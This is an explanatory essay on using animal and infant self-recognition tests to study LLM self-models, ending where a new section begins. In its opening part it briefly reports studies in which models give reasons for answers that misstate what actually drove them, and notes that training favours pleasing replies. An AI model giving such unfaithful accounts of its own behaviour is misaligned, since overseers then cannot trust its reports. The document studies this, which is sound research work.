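# Using Animal and Infant Tests of Self-Recognition to Study AI Self-Models

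## What the borrowed tests are and what passing them could show

Psychologists use mirror tests, false-belief tasks and metacognition tests to study what animals and young children know about themselves and about other minds. These subjects cannot explain what they know, or cannot explain it well, so experimenters set up situations in which having the knowledge changes what the subject does. In the 2020s researchers began to adapt all three kinds of test to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find out whether they have self-models. A self-model is information a system has about its own body, outputs, knowledge or internal states and can use to guide what it does. By this definition, a robot arm that stores its own length and uses it to plan its reach has a self-model, while a chatbot that writes "I feel tired" may not.

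### Three families of test

The best-known mirror test is the mark test. An experimenter puts a spot of colour where the subject can see it only in a mirror, such as on the forehead, and records whether the subject, in front of the mirror, investigates the spot on its own body. Gordon Gallup published the first such experiment on chimpanzees in 1970. An animal may also touch its forehead because the skin itches, so careful experimenters add a sham mark, an invisible one applied in the same way. A language model has no body to mark, so the usual substitute is own-text recognition, which means telling text one has written from text by others. Another option is to give the model a simulated body.

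A false-belief task tests whether the subject expects someone to act on a belief that is no longer true. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), uses the story of Maxi, who leaves his chocolate in the blue cupboard. While he is away, someone moves it to the green one, and the child is asked where Maxi will look. A child who answers "blue" rather than "green", where the chocolate now is, has apparently kept Maxi's belief apart from the facts. The test uses words, but the child only has to predict an action, not describe its own thinking. With infants, experimenters drop the question and measure where the infant looks, or for how long. The task concerns other people's minds, but it bears on self-models because the same skill, applied to one's own past mistakes, would yield knowledge about oneself.

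Metacognition is monitoring one's own knowledge or mental states and acting on the results. The standard animal version is the opt-out test, in which the animal faces perception or memory problems of varying difficulty and may decline any of them. If the problems it declines are mostly ones it would have got wrong, it seems to have some signal of its own uncertainty. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) describes a second animal design, in which experimenters test whether an animal forecasts its own behaviour by watching whether it picks a tool or hides food for a need it does not have yet.

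### Why give these tests to a system that can talk

A language model's answers to questions about itself are hard to trust, though asking seems quicker than testing. Models learn from a large share of everything people have written, including introspective writing, and their training favours plausible and pleasing replies. This makes them, in Ackerman's words, "almost preternaturally ill-suited to trustworthy self reports". A model can also write equally well as a character who claims an inner life or as one who denies having one.

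When researchers can check a model's account of its own behaviour, the account is often wrong. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which the correct option came first in every multiple-choice example. The models followed this pattern but gave other reasons for their choices. People do something similar, as Nisbett and Wilson showed in 1977, but that is not a reason to trust the model.

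An opt-out test avoids the problem because the experimenter scores the model's choice, even though the model expresses that choice in text. In one of Ackerman's games, the model either answers a question or hands it to a teammate, and the aim is to get the highest team score. The game doesn't reward statements about confidence.

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, make the general case for borrowing from animal research. They start from what they call the cognition thesis, that cognition can arise in many structurally different systems if their parts are arranged in the right way. Anyone who takes this seriously needs ways to compare unlike minds, and comparative psychologists have worked on those for over a century, learning partly from their mistakes. Dogs, for example, did badly on a task in which the experimenter hides a treat in a container,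 moves the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there and then shows that the container is empty. Early researchers concluded that dogs cannot keep track of hidden objects. Later work suggested that the dogs had been following the container, and that they do keep track of hidden objects when tested in other ways.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, urged machine-learning researchers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference to do the same. The written version of her talk, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, treats babies and animals as "alien intelligences" that psychologists already know how to test. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* lists several other groups who have made similar proposals. These proposals don't presuppose that language models have minds, and a sceptic would need the same controls to show that they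 don't. The more serious worry is that a test that is valid for one kind of subject may not be valid for another. For example, a language model, unlike a chimpanzee, has very probably been trained on the literature about chimpanzees and mirrors.

### How a language model works, as far as the tests require

A language model handles text as tokens, which are chunks of characters that often occur together. A common number such as "100" may be one token, so the model does not receive it as three digits. Voudouris and colleagues attribute much of the trouble models had with long sums to this grouping. The context window is the stretch of tokens a model can take in at once, which includes the conversation so far and any documents supplied with it.

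Chat software divides the text a model reads into roles. The system role holds the developer's standing instructions, the user role holds what the person types, and the assistant role holds the model's replies. The model receives all of it as one sequence, with markers where the role changes. An experimenter can therefore put words in the assistant role that the model never wrote, which is roughly the textual equivalent of painting a spot on a forehead.

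A forward pass is one run of the calculation that turns the tokens in the context window into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the calculation again. Activations are the intermediate numbers inside a forward pass, and they change with the input. Weights are the numbers that store what the model has learned, and they stay the same until someone trains the model further. Many models also write a reasoning trace before the answer, which is text they use to work through a problem in steps. Success with a trace is therefore poor evidence of what the model could do in one forward pass.

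In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and post-training then shapes it into an assistant. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model from one moment in this process. Researchers can run the same test on successive checkpoints to look for when an ability appears. They can also choose the text a model is trained on, a degree of control that developmental psychologists don't have over children's experience. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) compares this to the controlled rearing of newborn chicks, in which experimenters can manipulate the chicks' early visual experience.

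Test results are hard to compare when it is unclear whether they describe a model alone or a model combined with other software. Many current systems add software that keeps notes, runs programs and feeds their output back to the model. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that the combined system may have a capacity that the model alone lacks. For example, a model that consults a file about its own past errors might do well on a metacognition test that it would fail without the file.

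### Clever Hans, and the child who misunderstands

Psychologists' standard warning about false positives is the case of Clever Hans, a horse who appeared to do arithmetic, read and tell the time, tapping out the answers with his hoof. A commission examined him in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested him, varying one thing at a time. Pfungst reports in *Clever Hans* that 90 to 100% of the horse's answers were right when the questioner knew the answer, and at most 10% when the questioner did not. When Pfungst fitted him with large blinders, Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, and in two of the 35 in which he certainly could not.

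Hans was responding to small movements that questioners made. A questioner leaned forward slightly after asking the problem, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Most questioners did not know they were making these movements.

An earlier round of 108 trials, with smaller blinders, nearly hid Hans's dependence on seeing the questioner. In 39 of these trials, nobody could tell whether he had looked around the blinders, and he answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten counted such trials as "unseen". On Pfungst's figures, that raises Hans's score without sight of the questioner from 24% to about 53%.

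The head movement was a confound, a factor other than the ability under study that could produce the same result. Careful researchers can miss confounds too. Mitchell describes a 2007 study in which infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and then mostly reached for the helper. The experimenters had controlled for several simpler explanations. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill in the helping scene but didn't bounce in the other scene. When they moved the bounce, the infants' preference moved with it. The original team disputed this, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

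A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability it is meant to measure. Hans's arithmetic test had very little construct validity because it measured how well the horse could read people, a skill at which he excelled.

A test can also produce a false negative, when someone fails it despite having the ability it is meant to detect. A child may fail the Maxi task because she misunderstands the wording. She might take "Where will Maxi look?" to mean "Where should he look?", and sensibly say green. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied this distinction to comparisons of people with machines. Poor motor control, for example, hides what babies know about gravity. They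 drop their toys as if they knew nothing about it, yet they stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one that rests on a surface.

Some failures remain even after the obvious constraint is removed. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, but that could be because of their vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. Firestone counts this as better evidence of a missing competence than the failure to speak.

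People who test language models tend to be quicker to suspect that a success overstates a model's ability than that a failure understates it, as Millière and Rathkopf argue in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024). A single study can produce both kinds of misleading result. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models 480 puzzles in which the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another and applies the rule to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 solved 77% when the grids came as tables of numbers, against 73% for people, who saw pictures. But the models' stated rules often relied on arbitrary details of the encoding, such as sorting shapes by the number that stood for their colour. With pictures, o3 solved only about 6%. Yet a substantial share of the rules the models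 wrote down were the intended ones, so in those cases they had found the pattern but could not draw the answer.

### Four claims that a pass might support

If a model passes one of these tests, someone might conclude that the behaviour occurred, that a general ability produced it, that the ability uses a self-model, or that the model is conscious. Each successive conclusion needs additional evidence.

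To show that the behaviour occurs, a researcher needs enough trials and a suitable baseline, which is not always chance. In another of Ackerman's games, the experimenter tells a model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing it that answer, and has it answer again. The model succeeds if it chooses something different. Models change their answers fairly often just because the prompt has changed, so Ackerman also ran a version with the neutral message that the first response was "lost in transmission", and counted only the changes above the rate in that version. The first claim, that the behaviour occurs, was true of Clever Hans, who did tap the right number.

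A general ability should carry over to cases that look different and fail where it ought to fail. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) describes abilities as "multi-track dispositions to succeed", meaning that one kind of success is not enough. If the cupboards in the Maxi story have transparent doors, Maxi can see the chocolate when he comes back, and the right answer changes from blue to green. A model that still answers "blue" has matched the familiar shape of the story. Such variations, together with controls for each plausible confound, can make a general ability the best explanation of a model's success, but they cannot rule out shortcuts that the tester has not thought of.

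It is harder to infer a self-model, because many successes have a first-order explanation, which appeals only to the processing of the task. A second-order explanation adds a representation of that processing. A model that hands over difficult questions may be monitoring its own confidence, or it may have learned that long questions full of symbols tend to be hard for anyone. Ackerman therefore controls statistically for question length, topic and similar surface features. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that report something odd in their own internal states. They may be representing those states, or only responding to irregularity. Evidence of privileged access would help distinguish these explanations. A model has privileged access if it can access facts about its own internal states that nobody could work out from the input alone.

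Researchers can also examine a model's internal activations, with a precision that animal psychologists can rarely match. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish evidence that activations encode some information from evidence that the model uses it. Their clearest example is a small model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information out of activations, and recovered the whole board from the model. But a strong enough probe can work out the answer by itself, and a model may not use information that it encodes. The researchers therefore edited the board inside the model, and its predicted moves became legal for the edited board. If a similar edit to a model's stored estimate of its own knowledge produced a matching change in what it declines to answer, that would strongly support a self-model. Very little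 work of this kind exists so far. Even a perfect experiment using the Maxi story would show only that the AI has a model of Maxi, not that it has a model of itself.

None of the tests establishes consciousness in the sense that there is something it is like to be the system. Inferring that from a test result would require an accepted theory of which behaviours or mechanisms accompany experience, and no such theory exists. Some theorists hold that the right computations are sufficient and others that consciousness depends on being a living body, so they can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a system is conscious. Ackerman notes that some philosophical views treat self-awareness as necessary for consciousness, but a system could meet a necessary condition without being conscious. Failing the tests doesn't rule out consciousness either, since most animals do poorly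 on tests of metacognition and of understanding other minds, yet are plausibly sentient. Meertens and colleagues prefer that researchers evaluate awareness, by which they mean a system's capacity to take in, store and use information in pursuit of a goal. Awareness in that sense comes in degrees, and researchers can measure it without deciding whether the system is conscious.

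## Running the mirror test on animals and infants

Gallup watched chimpanzees in front of mirrors and believed that they came to recognise themselves. He expected other psychologists to doubt his interpretation, so he checked it by devising the mark test, in which observers could count how often an animal touched a spot of dye. Critics have since looked for other reasons why an animal might touch the spot, and most of the test's controls exist to rule out one of those reasons.

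### Gallup's chimpanzees

The subjects in 1970 were four young, wild-born chimpanzees. Shmuely (2026) describes the set-up in *Simian Selves*, a history of the test and its later use in court. Each animal lived alone in a small cage, and after two days the researchers placed a mirror in front of it. Over the next ten days, each chimpanzee spent 80 hours in front of the mirror.

At first the chimpanzees bobbed, vocalised and made threats, as they would to a stranger. After two or three days, as Gallup recalls in *Self-Recognition in Primates* (1977), they began to use the mirror to examine themselves. They groomed parts of their bodies they could not otherwise see, picked food from between their teeth, blew bubbles and made faces.

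Gallup then anaesthetised each chimpanzee, took the mirror away, and painted red dye on one eyebrow ridge and the top half of the opposite ear, where the animal could not see it without a mirror. Because the chimpanzee was unconscious, it could not notice being marked. Gallup had tried the dye on his own skin some days earlier to make sure it had no smell or feel.

Once the animals had recovered, observers watched them for 30 minutes without the mirror and counted how often they touched the marked skin. Epstein and Koerner (1986), in *The Self-Concept and Other Daemons*, report a single touch. With the mirror back for another 30 minutes, each chimpanzee touched its marks between four and ten times. Gallup puts the increase at more than 25-fold. The chimpanzees also spent about four times as long looking at the mirror as they had before. After touching the dye, some examined their fingers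 or even sniffed them, and the sniffing is hard to explain as idle face-touching.

Gallup also marked two chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror. They ignored the dye and treated the reflection as another animal. Without this comparison, a critic could argue that any chimpanzee would touch its own brow when it saw a chimpanzee with a red brow. Gallup concluded that the other four had learned to recognise themselves during their ten days with the mirror. But two animals watched for half an hour are a weak control, and this weakness became important decades later in the dispute over fish.

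None of the monkeys in the same study touched their marks. Four stump-tailed macaques and two rhesus monkeys had 168 hours with a mirror, and four cynomolgus macaques had 250. Gallup later gave one macaque more than 2,400 hours over five months, with the same result.

One weakness of the design is that the period without the mirror always came first. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes noticed in the 1990s that the chimpanzees might still have been groggy during that half hour. As the anaesthetic wore off they would go back to touching their faces as often as usual, and some of those touches would land on the dye by chance. This could also explain why monkeys fail, since in one study chimpanzees touched their faces about six times in five minutes and monkeys less than once. (Gallup's group got a much higher figure for monkeys.)

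Heyes (1995), in *Self-recognition in primates*, also showed that other laboratories had found much weaker effects than Gallup's. Thirty chimpanzees in a 1993 study touched their marks 2.5 times on average without the mirror and 3.9 times with it, and the individual scores varied widely. In another study, only one of eleven chimpanzees touched its marks more when the mirror was there. She proposed a better experiment:

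- Mark one eyebrow and the opposite ear, and leave the other eyebrow and ear bare as a comparison.
- Film the animal with and without a mirror, with nobody in the room who could give it cues, as Clever Hans's questioners did.
- Have people who do not know which places carry marks count the touches to all four.

If chimpanzees recognise themselves, they should touch the marked places more than the bare ones, but only when they have the mirror.

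Povinelli and colleagues made this comparison in 1997. *The Mirror Test*, by Gallup, Anderson and Shillito, reports that the chimpanzees touched the marked places almost exclusively, and only when they could see themselves. Their interest was highest just after the mirror appeared and then fell, whereas recovery from an anaesthetic should produce a gradual rise. This answers the anaesthetic objection well for the chimpanzees that pass, but across studies only about 40% of 97 chimpanzees have passed.

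### The rouge test for infants

Beulah Amsterdam, working independently of Gallup, published a version of the mirror test for infants in 1972. The mother smeared rouge on the side of her child's nose and encouraged the child to look in a mirror. Children passed if they touched their noses, and 65% of those aged 20 to 24 months did.

The infant rouge test is gentler than Gallup's procedure but much less controlled. The child is awake and can feel the rouge being applied. It can also see the side of its own nose, as Epstein and Koerner point out, so it may know about the mark before it looks in the mirror. The person urging it to look knows where the rouge is and may cue the child unintentionally, a problem Pfungst learned to watch for.

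Bard, Todd and colleagues note in *Self-awareness in human and chimpanzee infants* that researchers who study animals have since mostly followed Gallup's model, while those who study children have followed a different one. A toddler's pass and a chimpanzee's pass are therefore not quite the same measurement, though people often compare them as if they were.

### Which control prevents which error

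Gallup relied on a dye that he himself could not feel and on the half hour without the mirror, and he used no sham mark. Later experimenters often use both a sham mark and a period without the mirror, and an animal could pass either control and fail the other. A period with the real mark but no mirror shows whether the animal can feel, smell or directly see the mark. A sham mark with the mirror in place shows whether the mirror itself, perhaps by exciting the animal, makes it touch a spot that the experimenter has handled.

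These controls guard against false positives. The mark test also produces false negatives, because an animal may recognise itself but ignore a spot on its forehead that it doesn't mind. Gallup's group therefore began to put a second mark where the animal could see it directly, such as on the wrist or belly. In one experiment a rhesus monkey touched the dye on her belly, and her infant groomed the dye on her eyebrow. Both evidently cared about dye, but neither touched its own eyebrow. *Mirror self-recognition in gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)* reviews an experiment in which four gorillas likewise took an interest in marks on their wrists but never touched the ones on their faces. A failure to touch the face mark is more informative when the animal has shown that it cares about dye.

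Children may leave the mark alone for social reasons. Broesch and colleagues reported in 2011 that almost none of 82 Kenyan children, aged 18 months to six years, touched or removed a mark they could see in a mirror. They then tested children aged about three to four and a half in several countries. Most of the American and Canadian children reached for the mark, but far fewer did in Fiji, Saint Lucia, Grenada and Peru. Children who find a strange mark on their face in front of an unfamiliar adult may not know whether they are allowed to remove it. This explanation is far more plausible than the idea that five-year-olds in rural Kenya have no sense of themselves. Broesch and colleagues questioned whether the mark test is a valid measure of self-concept across cultures.

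A mirror is also a poor choice for an animal that knows the world mainly by smell. Alexandra Horowitz used samples of dogs' own urine to build what she called an "olfactory mirror" for them. *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* (de Waal, 2019) summarises the result: the dogs paid more attention to their own urine with a new odour added than to either alone. The added odour serves the same purpose as the dye, and presenting it by itself rules out the possibility that the dogs were merely interested in something new. To show self-recognition, a smell test must also rule out the possibility that dogs investigate any familiar smell that has changed, for instance by adding the same odour to the urine of a dog they live with.

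### The cleaner wrasse

The controls have been tested hardest in a dispute about the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off the skin of larger fish. It has no hands, but like many fish it scrapes itself against rocks or sand when something bothers its skin. Kohda, Hotta and colleagues (2019), in *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, reasoned that a cleaner wrasse would notice a brown spot that looked like a parasite and could try to scrape it off. They added that a fish acting out of habit would bite at the spot in the mirror, as it bites parasites on other fish.

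Painting a fish is impractical because of the mucus on its skin, so the researchers injected a dab of coloured gel under the skin while the fish was under anaesthetic. They marked four fish on the throat and four on the head, but in the end counted only throat scraping, because the fish sometimes scraped their heads anyway. Each fish went through four periods:

1. no mark, with the mirror
2. a transparent sham mark, with the mirror
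3. a brown mark, with the mirror covered
4. a brown mark, with the mirror uncovered

Three of the four throat-marked fish scraped their throats in the last period, 37 times in total. None did so in any earlier period. Oddly, the fish that scraped most was one the researchers had already counted as a failure. In its first days with the mirror, it had shown little aggression and few of the strange movements, such as swimming upside down, that they interpreted as checking whether the reflection moved too.

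The reviewers disagreed about the paper, and the journal printed it alongside a commentary by its academic editor, the primatologist Frans de Waal. De Waal objected that the injection was probably painful or at least irritating. The sham mark shows that the sensation alone does not make a fish scrape, but the experiment did not control for the combination of feeling something and seeing a mark. Rhesus monkeys provided a precedent. They ignore painted marks, but Rajala, Reininger and colleagues (2010), in *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror*, observed monkeys with surgical head implants using mirrors to groom around the implants. De Waal calls this a "Felt Mark Test" and places the fish with the monkeys, at an intermediate level of self-awareness. He was also unimpressed by the scraping, a single stereotyped movement that many fish make.

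Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues replied with a larger set of experiments in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (2022). The table gives the average number of throat scrapes per hour.

| Condition | Fish | Without a mirror | With a mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent sham mark | 8 | – | 0 |
| Brown mark | 14 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Blue or green mark | 6 | 0 | 0 |
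| Brown mark, injected about 3 mm deep | 6 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Brown mark, fish new to mirrors | 9 | – | 0.4 |
| Brown mark, facing another marked fish through glass | 6 | 0 | – |

All 14 fish in the standard test scraped the brown mark, and only when the mirror was uncovered. Including the 2019 fish, 17 of 18 scraped the mark, a far higher rate than in chimpanzees. Deep injections, which left an irritating mark, made fish scrape with or without a mirror. The ordinary injection caused no scraping without a mirror, so it probably doesn't itch much.

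Two other rows of the table bear on de Waal's worry about sensation and sight together. Fish with blue or green marks had the same kind of injection and could see the mark in the mirror, but they didn't scrape. (These fish always got the brown mark last, after two earlier injections, but they scraped it no more than fish that had no coloured marks first.) Fish that had been injected and saw a parasite-like spot on another fish through glass didn't scrape either. So the fish has to see the right sort of mark in the mirror. A faint sensation might still help it connect the spot in the mirror with its own throat, which is roughly what de Waal thinks happens in monkeys. The researchers concede that the injection is a weakness and see no way around it in fish.

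Five of the nine fish that had never seen a mirror before scraped their throats within two hours. By Gallup's logic they should have ignored the mark, as his two inexperienced chimpanzees did. The five scraped less often than experienced fish and tended to start later, but the researchers admitted that sceptics would take scraping by inexperienced fish as evidence against self-recognition. They also pointed out that nobody knows what Gallup's two chimpanzees would have done if given two hours instead of 30 minutes.

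An animal might pass the mark test just by noticing that the reflection moves when it does, so the group next used photographs, which remove that cue. In *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, Kohda, Bshary and colleagues (2023) first showed each of ten fish photographs of itself and of strangers. Before the fish had seen a mirror, they attacked both about equally, around 25 times in five minutes. After they had passed the mark test, they attacked the photographs of strangers about 20 times and those of themselves once or twice. The difference depended on the face, since a picture with the fish's own face on a stranger's body drew about two attacks, while one with a stranger's face on the fish's own body drew 19.

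These results might only show that the fish had got used to a familiar face, so the researchers compared attacks on a fish's own picture with attacks on a picture of a neighbour it knew. The neighbour's picture drew about six times as many. In the last experiment, eight fish that had never been through the marking procedure each saw a photograph of itself with a brown spot on the throat. Six of them scraped their own throats. None did so when shown an unmarked picture of itself or a marked picture of a familiar fish.

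This is the best answer so far to de Waal, because these fish had nothing under their skin to feel. The numbers are small, though. One fish made 14 of the 22 scrapes, and of the six fish that passed, three scraped only once.

The most recent study makes the awkward result of 2022 its main finding. In *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) marked nine fish that had never seen a mirror, and filmed them from the moment one was uncovered. Most attacked the reflection at first. All nine then went through a phase of approaching the reflection, lining themselves up with it and apparently watching it, which the researchers interpret as testing whether it moved with them. Six scraped their throats within two hours, always after this phase had ended. On later days, three fish carried bits of shrimp up the tank, dropped them beside the mirror and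 followed them down.

Sogawa and colleagues conclude that the fish must have had a sense of self before they first saw a mirror, because they could not have learned to recognise themselves so quickly. This inference is weak, because a fish that spends half an hour in front of a mirror sees thousands of its own movements copied exactly, and that may be plenty of time to learn from them. Sogawa and colleagues also use the first scrape to date the moment of recognition and interpret behaviour before and after it accordingly, so anyone who doubts that scraping shows recognition has no reason to accept those interpretations.

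The scraping looks well established after four rounds of experiments, but all four came from the same laboratory in Osaka. Gallup and his colleague James Anderson want positive results from different laboratories, if possible, before they accept that a species has passed. Gallup still accepts only chimpanzees and orangutans as having passed among non-human animals. Researchers also have not settled whether a scraping fish is investigating its own body or making a stock response to a parasite on a familiar image, or whether quick success by inexperienced fish counts for or against self-recognition.

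The Osaka group has changed its mind about what a pass means, though the fish have behaved in much the same way throughout. In 2019 the group wrote that the fish passed the test but that this did not make them self-aware. By 2025 it was proposing that self-awareness goes back at least 450 million years, to the early bony fishes.

### Animals trained to pass

In 1981, Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner set out to show that training alone can get an animal through the mark test. If it can, a pass may be better evidence of the animal's training than of any idea it has of itself. They taught three pigeons two separate skills over ten days. The birds first learned, without a mirror, to peck at blue dots stuck on parts of their bodies that they could see. They then learned to use a mirror to find dots that flashed briefly on the walls and floor of their chamber. The birds never got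 food for using the mirror to find a dot on themselves.

For the test, each pigeon had a dot on its breast and wore a bib that hid the dot whenever the bird lowered its head. Epstein and Koerner report that none of the pigeons pecked at the dot during three minutes without the mirror. With the mirror uncovered, they pecked towards the dot a total of 29 times in three minutes. One bird also wore the bib without a dot and made no such pecks.

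Researchers disagree about whether this result can be replicated. De Waal says that replication has proved impossible, and Gallup and colleagues say that it is difficult if not impossible. They are referring to a group that struggled to train two pigeons and gave up on one after nearly a year. Epstein and Koerner cite a successful replication with four out of four birds. The original result probably stands, because a failure to complete the training gives little evidence of what trained birds would do.

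Monkeys have also passed after training. In a 2015 experiment, Chang and colleagues placed rhesus monkeys in front of a mirror, shone an irritating laser on their faces, and rewarded them with food for touching the spot. After thousands of trials the monkeys touched dye marks on their own faces, but according to de Waal they also touched marks on walls and on other monkeys. That looks more like a habit of touching spots than self-recognition.

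The same group's 2017 experiment is harder to dismiss. This time the laser was harmless, and during training it fell on a board beside the monkey, where the monkey could see it only in the mirror. The monkey had to reach out and touch the spot accurately, and so learned to match where it felt its hand to be with what it saw. After several weeks the experimenters shone the light on the monkeys' faces for the first time, and all three monkeys touched the right place. They then passed an ordinary mark test in their home cages. They also began to use mirrors there to look at parts of their bodies they couldn't normally see, which untrained monkeys did not do.

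### Self-concept, bodily feedback or matched movement

An animal that uses a mirror to find a mark on its body has at least a modest self-model. Gallup thinks passing the test shows much more. In *The Mirror Test*, he and his colleagues argue that an animal must already have a sense of self to work out whose reflection it is seeing. They also suggest that such an animal can use its own experience to understand what others know and want.

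Gallup's group dismisses the pigeon results because, it argues, training the birds was like giving people the answers to an IQ test. This is a little unfair, since the pigeons had to combine two skills they had learned separately. The group's better argument is that Gallup designed the mark test to confirm what he had already seen chimpanzees do spontaneously with mirrors. A pigeon that really recognised itself should therefore also preen in front of the mirror, but the pigeons didn't. The monkeys in the 2017 study, however, did start to inspect themselves without a reward. To keep explaining self-recognition by a self-concept, Gallup would have to say either that a few weeks of reaching for a light gave the monkeys one, or that they had one all along and decades of failed mark tests missed it.

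Heyes denies that passing the mirror test would show a self-concept, even in a flawless experiment. In a 1994 paper she argued that, to pass, an animal needs only to tell feedback from its own body apart from other things it senses, which any animal that can move around without bumping into things already does. A mirror provides the same kind of feedback in an unfamiliar place, and the animal has to learn to use it there. On this account, the trained pigeons and monkeys did what chimpanzees do, with more help. She also notes that chimpanzees' self-directed behaviour in front of mirrors increases up to the age of about 15 and then drops sharply in mature adults, and it would be strange if they acquired a self-concept as they grew up and then lost it.

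Heyes's account doesn't easily explain why, if the basic requirement is so common, chimpanzees pass the test within days while a macaque fails after 2,400 hours with a mirror. She doubted that the evidence for chimpanzees was sound, but that doubt became harder to maintain after 1997. She could still say that monkeys have the capacity but rarely learn to pass without help, and the 2017 experiment gives some support for this.

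A more specific proposal is that the animal notices that the figure in the mirror moves exactly as it feels itself moving, and so comes to treat the figure as a view of its own body. It doesn't need to know what it looks like or to think about itself. The proposal fits the trained monkeys best, because they learned to match felt and seen position. It also fits a Japanese macaque in *Neural Evidence of Mirror Self-Recognition in the Secondary Somatosensory Cortex of Macaque*. The experimenters touched her and moved her limbs while she sat in front of a mirror, without rewarding her for self-directed behaviour. She ended up touching laser spots on her body that she could see only in the mirror, and grooming hidden parts of herself.

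A photograph doesn't move, so an animal cannot recognise itself in one by matching its own movements to those of the image. Kohda and colleagues therefore take their 2023 results as evidence that cleaner fish have a mental image of their own faces. But they also suggest that a fish gets this image by first matching its movements to those of its reflection. If so, matching explains how the fish first comes to recognise itself, and its memory for faces, which it already uses to tell its neighbours apart, explains how it then recognises itself in a photograph. A fish could do both without the self-concept that Gallup had in mind.

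## Building a mirror test for a model that reads and writes text

A cleaner fish in front of a mirror has a body, an image that moves when it moves, and a spot that it can see only in the image. A chat model has only text, so researchers who give it a mark test must choose text to stand for the body, a way to show that text back to the model, and a change to serve as the mark. They have tried several combinations, and each leaves out part of the animal test.

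| Test | What the model must do | What the test keeps | What the test loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-text recognition | Pick out text it wrote from text by others | The subject meets something of its own among things that are not | There is no mark, and nothing responds to what the subject does |
| Edited text | Find the part of its own story that someone has changed | There is a foreign mark on something the subject produced | The experimenter tells the subject that there is a mark to look for |
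| Chat screenshots | Notice that a picture shows the current conversation | The image changes when the subject acts | There is no mark, and the picture may show the subject's name |
| Turn recognition | Say whether an earlier message was its own or the user's | The subject must separate what comes from itself from what comes from outside | The software labels every message, and the subject need not have written any of them |

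Testing whether a model recognises its own text is more like the photograph experiments with cleaner fish than a mirror test. Tests that use edits or screenshots are closer to Gallup's procedure, but a model can pass those too without recognising itself.

### Edits, screenshots and a mirror game

*Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text* (Zhu, Bassman and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea of a mark most literally. One model wrote a story, another model (or sometimes the same one) rewrote part of it, and the writer had to identify the changed part. Across six frontier models and 36,000 stories, the writers did better than chance, by a margin that depended on the pair of models. Some models' insertions were much easier to detect than others', and one model might easily find a second model's edits while the second struggled to find the first's. The task was harder when the story was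 long or the edit was near the beginning or end.

A model can find the changed part without knowing that it wrote the rest, just as a reader can notice where a different author took over in a stranger's novel. Horowitz's experiment with dogs raised the same doubt. To address this, an experimenter can also give each edited story to models that did not write it, and count only how much better the model that wrote it does. The closest equivalent to a sham mark is an edit by that same model, which leaves any traces that rewriting leaves but doesn't introduce another writer's style.

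Screenshots of a chat can give a model an image that changes in response to what it writes. *ChatGPT can learn indirect control*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, builds on a demonstration in which a user sent several models screenshots of their ongoing conversation, and most of them soon recognized them. The post tests whether ChatGPT could also control the image. ChatGPT was challenged to make the next picture contain the names of the seven days of the week, but wasn't told that every picture would be a screenshot of the chat. It could do this only by writing the names in its own reply. It needed three pictures to succeed, and it succeeded in three of four attempts overall.

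Readers of the post soon noticed that the screenshots showed the label "ChatGPT" next to the model's replies, which confounded the test. When people sent only the text of a reply, the model mostly failed, though one person got a clear success on the third try. ChatGPT also mistook screenshots of a parallel conversation for the current one. It seems to have mainly recognised its name. A fairer version would leave out the name and mix screenshots of the current chat with screenshots of another, much as the Osaka group compared a mirror with another marked fish behind glass. Noticing a repeated reply would still prove little, because the original is in the context window and a few lines of code can match two strings.

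*A Mirror Test for LLMs*, another LessWrong post, describes a game that removes the name cue altogether. Chat software labels text in the assistant role as the model's own, so the post treats that text as the model's body. The game then hides the label. In each turn, the model writes one word, and the software shows it that word next to a word from another source, marked only "Source 1" and "Source 2". The model has up to 20 turns and one guess to identify which source it is. A model that understood its situation could write its own name or a nonsense string and look for it in the next turn.

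Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning switched on, won almost every time. It still won when the other source used words that Opus had produced in a neutral setting. But its reasoning traces show that it won by judging style. It singled out ornate words such as "Kaleidoscope" and "Luminescence", and concluded that the source with the fancier vocabulary was probably itself. When the other source used words from Opus's earlier games, Opus identified which of the two lists was more coherent. When the other source copied Opus's words one to three turns late and then continued with similar words, Opus's win rate fell to chance, because it never settled on a way to signal to itself.

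A chimpanzee can compare the movement it sees in a mirror with the movement it feels. In place of that feeling, a chat model has the labelled text in its context window as a record of what it wrote. The game removes the labels, so the model can only identify its own text by judging which words it would have written, as Opus did.

### The dispute over own-text recognition

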